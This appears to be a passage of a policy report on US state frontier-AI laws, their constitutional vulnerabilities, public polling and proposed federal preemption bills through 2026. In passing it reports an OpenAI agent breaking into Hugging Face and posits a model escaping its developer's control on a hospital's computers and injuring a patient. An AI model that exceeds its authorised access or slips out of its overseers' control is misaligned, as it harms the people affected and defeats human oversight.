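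Two states' laws would conflict if one required a safeguard that the other prohibited. The differences between the present frontier statutes don't create that kind of conflict. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline.

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) see more hope for challengers in the case. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, they argue that pork farmers had options that AI developers lack. They say farmers could keep separate herds, leave California or pass some costs on to consumers, while a developer can't limit a safety report to one state, may be unable to keep its model out of a state, and can't raise the price of a free product. They also doubt that paperwork makes anyone safer, and if it doesn't, there is little local benefit to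 weigh against the burden. They note that in 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota insulin-pricing law because it controlled sales outside the state.

Their reading relies on the minority in *Ross*. They write that four justices would have struck down the pork law, but those justices only wanted a lower court to reconsider it. Much of their argument also concerns startups and an early version of the RAISE Act, but the three enacted laws put their heavier duties on large developers, for which publishing a framework is a small expense. A court would probably struggle to call that burden clearly excessive.

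Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* replies to the Trump administration's plan to challenge state AI laws in court. In 1997 a federal judge struck down New York's restrictions on online adult content because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now do this, and AI companies already adjust their products to local law, so the essay argues that challengers should have to prove that compliance is infeasible. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh similarly argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether a service can reliably identify a user's state.

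Knowing where users are lets a company apply California's rule on what a chatbot may say to a child only in California. It helps much less with a rule on training, because the company would still need a second model to offer users elsewhere. Kalen (2026) argues in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries* that courts should stop weighing a law's burdens on interstate commerce and strike down only laws that discriminate against it on purpose, which would protect even training rules. The Supreme Court has not gone that far, so a state that set strict standards for training would run a real legal risk. A disclosure law looks fairly safe under the dormant Commerce Clause.

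Critics of state regulation seem to share some of this pessimism about the courts. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) complains that judges have become reluctant to weigh a law's local benefits against the harm it does elsewhere, and wants Congress and the executive branch to step in.

### Disclosure and free speech

A disclosure law has a different weakness, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to give plain facts about its product, but much stricter when the state demands opinions on a contested subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Perault and Ramaswamy see such rulings as a threat to AI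 disclosure laws, and the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also warns of First Amendment problems.

SB 53 requires companies to state both facts, such as whether an outside evaluator tested a model, and disputed judgments, such as whether the model poses a catastrophic risk. California could answer that the company chooses its own standards and that the state demands no particular conclusion, but a court may not find that sufficient.

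The closest test so far concerns another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what went into their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal district court to block the law, and the court refused. By July 2026 California was asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The free speech objection doesn't help settle which level of government should act, because the First Amendment would restrict a federal disclosure law in the same way.

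No court is known to have ruled on whether SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's law is constitutional, and the last two have not yet taken effect. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The court blocked enforcement, but the case settles little about frontier models because the act regulated uses of AI.

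### What Americans say they want

Opinion polls can test one part of the democratic objection, Ball and Rozenshtein's worry that California's attitude to risk is unrepresentative. But the two sides' polls on SB 1047 suggest that results can depend on how the bill is described. In late August 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Seventy percent supported it and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and jobs leaving the state. It found 28% in favor and 46% against.

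The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the institute's question left out every argument against the bill. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were reacting to the description they were given.

National polls found similar support. In a YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate sponsored SB 1047, 78% of registered voters supported the bill. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. If these figures are even roughly right, Californians are not unusually cautious about AI.

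Few polls ask which government should make the rules. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025), by Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI, defends state laws. It cites an Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. If anything, that suggests people would like Washington to do the job. Hester and Marcus also cite a Pew survey in which 67% doubted that government oversight would be sufficient or timely. In a 2025 poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, voters opposed Congress blocking state AI laws by about three to one. People can consistently want a national regulator and want their state to keep its powers until they get one.

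None of this gives an Ohioan a vote in California. Someone in Ohio who likes SB 53 today cannot vote out California's legislators if they pass a much harsher law next year, and the lack of a vote matters more the harsher the law is.

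## Should Congress override state frontier AI laws?

Ohioans elect members of Congress, so a federal law on frontier models would give them the say they lack in California's legislature. But Congress could pass such a law and still let states add to it. The usual argument for also overriding state laws is that they form a patchwork, in which one company must obey many different rules at once.

### The patchwork argument

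In May 2025, Frazier and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, warned in Lawfare that legislators had already proposed about 1,000 AI bills that year, most of them in the states. They feared developers would spend their time tracking and reconciling these laws instead of building products, and that small companies with few lawyers would suffer most. Thierer has cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access while the industry was young. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, and trade associations such as NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, also called for a national approach.

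Frontier developers face a much smaller problem than the number of bills suggests. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, reports that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it, and 16 set up bodies to study AI.

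Bills on frontier models are much rarer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compares six: SB 1047, the three enacted laws, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that were still at an early stage in mid-2026. The three enacted laws make up about 2% of the state AI enactments that the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted. Frontier developers must also obey some of the other laws, such as those on chatbots for children, and would still have to if Congress overrode SB 53.

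The three laws also agree on most points, and apart from the Illinois audit, most of their differences are small. For example, New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current ownership and business information on file with the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a company discovers that it has lost control of a model running on a hospital's computers and that a patient has been injured. The danger has passed. California and New York define a critical safety incident identically, so the company's lawyers need to decide only once whether this event qualifies. The company must report to New York's new AI office by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16. It can send California much the same report it writes for New York. If the patient were still in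 danger of dying, both states would require notice within 24 hours.

The second report costs a company of this size very little. The two agencies might later disagree about what counts as an incident, or New York might use its rulemaking power to require more. But there are ways to limit duplication without preemption. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

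So the patchwork argument is mostly a forecast for frontier models, though a reasonable one. If California adopted the standards and independent testing that Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026, and New York designed its own tests, a developer might have to evaluate the same model twice by different methods. That would cost far more than sending a report to two offices.

### The moratorium and the executive order

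Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without putting anything in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill. It would have prevented states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, whether it concerned frontier models or fake images of political candidates. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. In *AI Federalism*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI describes how the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years, exempted laws that were not specific to AI, and applied it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money.

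Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to the five-year version and then withdrew her support a day later. She thought it could still undermine state laws protecting children and artists. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate a performer's voice. Blackburn said Congress should not block such laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy. On July 1 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

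Forty state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop the proposal, which would have suspended state laws they enforce, including those on deepfakes and voice-cloning scams. Seventeen Republican governors objected too. AI safety groups also opposed it because they expected states to pass the first binding American rules on catastrophic risk. Much of this coalition was defending laws on how AI is used, which suggests that a proposal limited to frontier models might meet less resistance.

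Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to add preemption to the yearly defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. As CSIS explains, the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funds from those with "onerous" AI laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, had championed the effort, and the order gave him a part in identifying objectionable state laws and drafting a proposal for Congress. Sacks said the administration would oppose the most burdensome state laws but leave child-safety laws alone.

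A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and this order did little to stop frontier legislation. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but that case concerned a law on uses of AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress set light national rules and preempt burdensome state ones. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states, though it is hard to know how many bills they would otherwise have passed.

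### Companies and investors

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle AI rules with implications for national security. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws. By August 2026, after its agent broke into Hugging Face, it was asking California to strengthen SB 53. In early December 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

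OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the incidents, but it also had a reputation to repair. Brockman had helped to fund the other side. In 2025 he and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first large donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and wanted a single national AI policy. The group opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

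Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. After the Assembly made many of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It opposed the moratorium in June 2025 and endorsed SB 53 that September, though it said it would prefer a federal law. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic had already published its own safety framework, so SB 53 added little burden for it while requiring its competitors to publish frameworks too.

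Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent of state rules on models. It fought SB 1047, arguing that the bill would hurt startups like those it funds. But its position on federal rules has changed. In December 2025 it published a plan for Congress that included a national transparency standard for AI models and left states free to police harmful uses.

Dean Ball, who argued for preemption with Rozenshtein in 2024, later praised SB 53, crediting its drafters with restraint and respect for technical reality. Later in 2025, after working in the White House that year, he proposed that Congress require slightly more transparency than the states did and, in return, preempt certain kinds of state law. Bullock calls the proposal a good starting point. Ball now works at OpenAI, which has an interest in what Congress decides, but he took this position before joining.

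### Floors, ceilings and past technologies

Congress can set a federal minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a federal maximum that they may not (a ceiling). Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days. Under a floor, the company in the hospital example would report to CAISI and still have to tell New York within 72 hours. Under a ceiling, it would report only to CAISI, and New York would lose its faster warning unless the federal law provided for one. If Congress preempted state law without making its own rules, no frontier AI law would require the company to tell any government.

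A federal floor would protect Ohioans even if California repealed its law. But California could still set stricter rules that affect Ohioans, so a floor only partly answers the democratic objection. A federal ceiling answers it fully, but if Congress sets the ceiling too low, no state could require more. Congress rarely passes technology laws, so a mistake could last for years.

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state law on a new technology, it usually made rules of its own. In the late 1980s, food companies faced a growing number of state proposals on nutrition labels and asked for a national law. Congress passed one, but made the rules tough and let states enforce them. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after that law took effect in 2016, Congress replaced it with a much weaker national standard. Preemption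 can therefore raise or lower protection, depending on what Congress puts in the federal law.

Congress has used preemption before to reduce regulation overall. In 1978 it cut back federal control of airline prices and routes and barred states from regulating them in its place. But Bullock points out that it left alone a large body of state aviation law, including airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. By then people had also been flying for decades and knew which rules they wanted to abolish, whereas the moratorium would have come before anyone could know what rules AI would need.

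Fu and Phillips-Robins argued in September 2025 that Congress did not need to preempt state AI law as a whole. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, where companies sell the same product nationwide and the federal government was building expertise. In their view, Congress has good reason to override a single state when its rule is unusual, badly designed and likely to spread. SB 53 hardly meets these conditions. A California power to shut down models might be unusual and have national effects, so the question would be whether it was badly designed.

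### The bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that the preemption clause had already brought Trahan "significant pushback". Her office replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state rules into national ones.

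That was largely true of its frontier provisions, some of which the sponsors took almost word for word from SB 53. But the draft also went further than SB 53. It would have required large developers to undergo an audit every six months by federally licensed auditors, who would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that an event could count as a critical safety incident under the draft even if nobody was hurt. The draft might well have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover. It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its limit for 2024.

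Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still thought Congress should reject it. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects, but the draft's wording was broader. Courts often consider a law's practical effect when deciding whether Congress has preempted it, so a state law on chatbots for children might fall if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. States would also have lost the chance to respond to new dangers from 2027 through 2029.

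Bullock was equally worried about Congress doing nothing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether. The government had no law designed for the purpose and gave Anthropic no proper hearing. Bullock argued that Washington would keep improvising until Congress gave it clear powers and limits. A federal agency could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets a company such as xAI comply with a brief, general one. But the agency would have to be willing to set them, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little concern about AI safety.

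Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would preempt new state obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders restricting a dangerous model. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft.

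Brad Carson, president of another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start at once and never expire, although the private audit system would take years to build. This flaw is serious but easy to fix. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the federal duty replacing it takes effect. It could also give preemption an end date, as the June draft did, so that a later Congress would have to look at the results.

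In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Congress was moving slowly. By September 17, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills its committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026).

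By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempted stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, did not sponsor the new version, though he and Trahan were still talking. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with two other new proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

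The bills differ in how much they require of developers. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like Trahan's, would rely on independent organizations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require people to keep meaningful control over AI research. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

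A federal floor of this kind would make it less urgent for California to act alone, because a national regulator could deal with a dangerous model wherever its developer was based. Companies would still face the patchwork of state rules they fear, since California could add its own standards and shutdown power. That may be sensible for the first few years, while nobody knows how well the federal regulator works. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed, so state laws would be needed in the meantime.

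None of the three bills is close to passing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. President Trump could still veto them.
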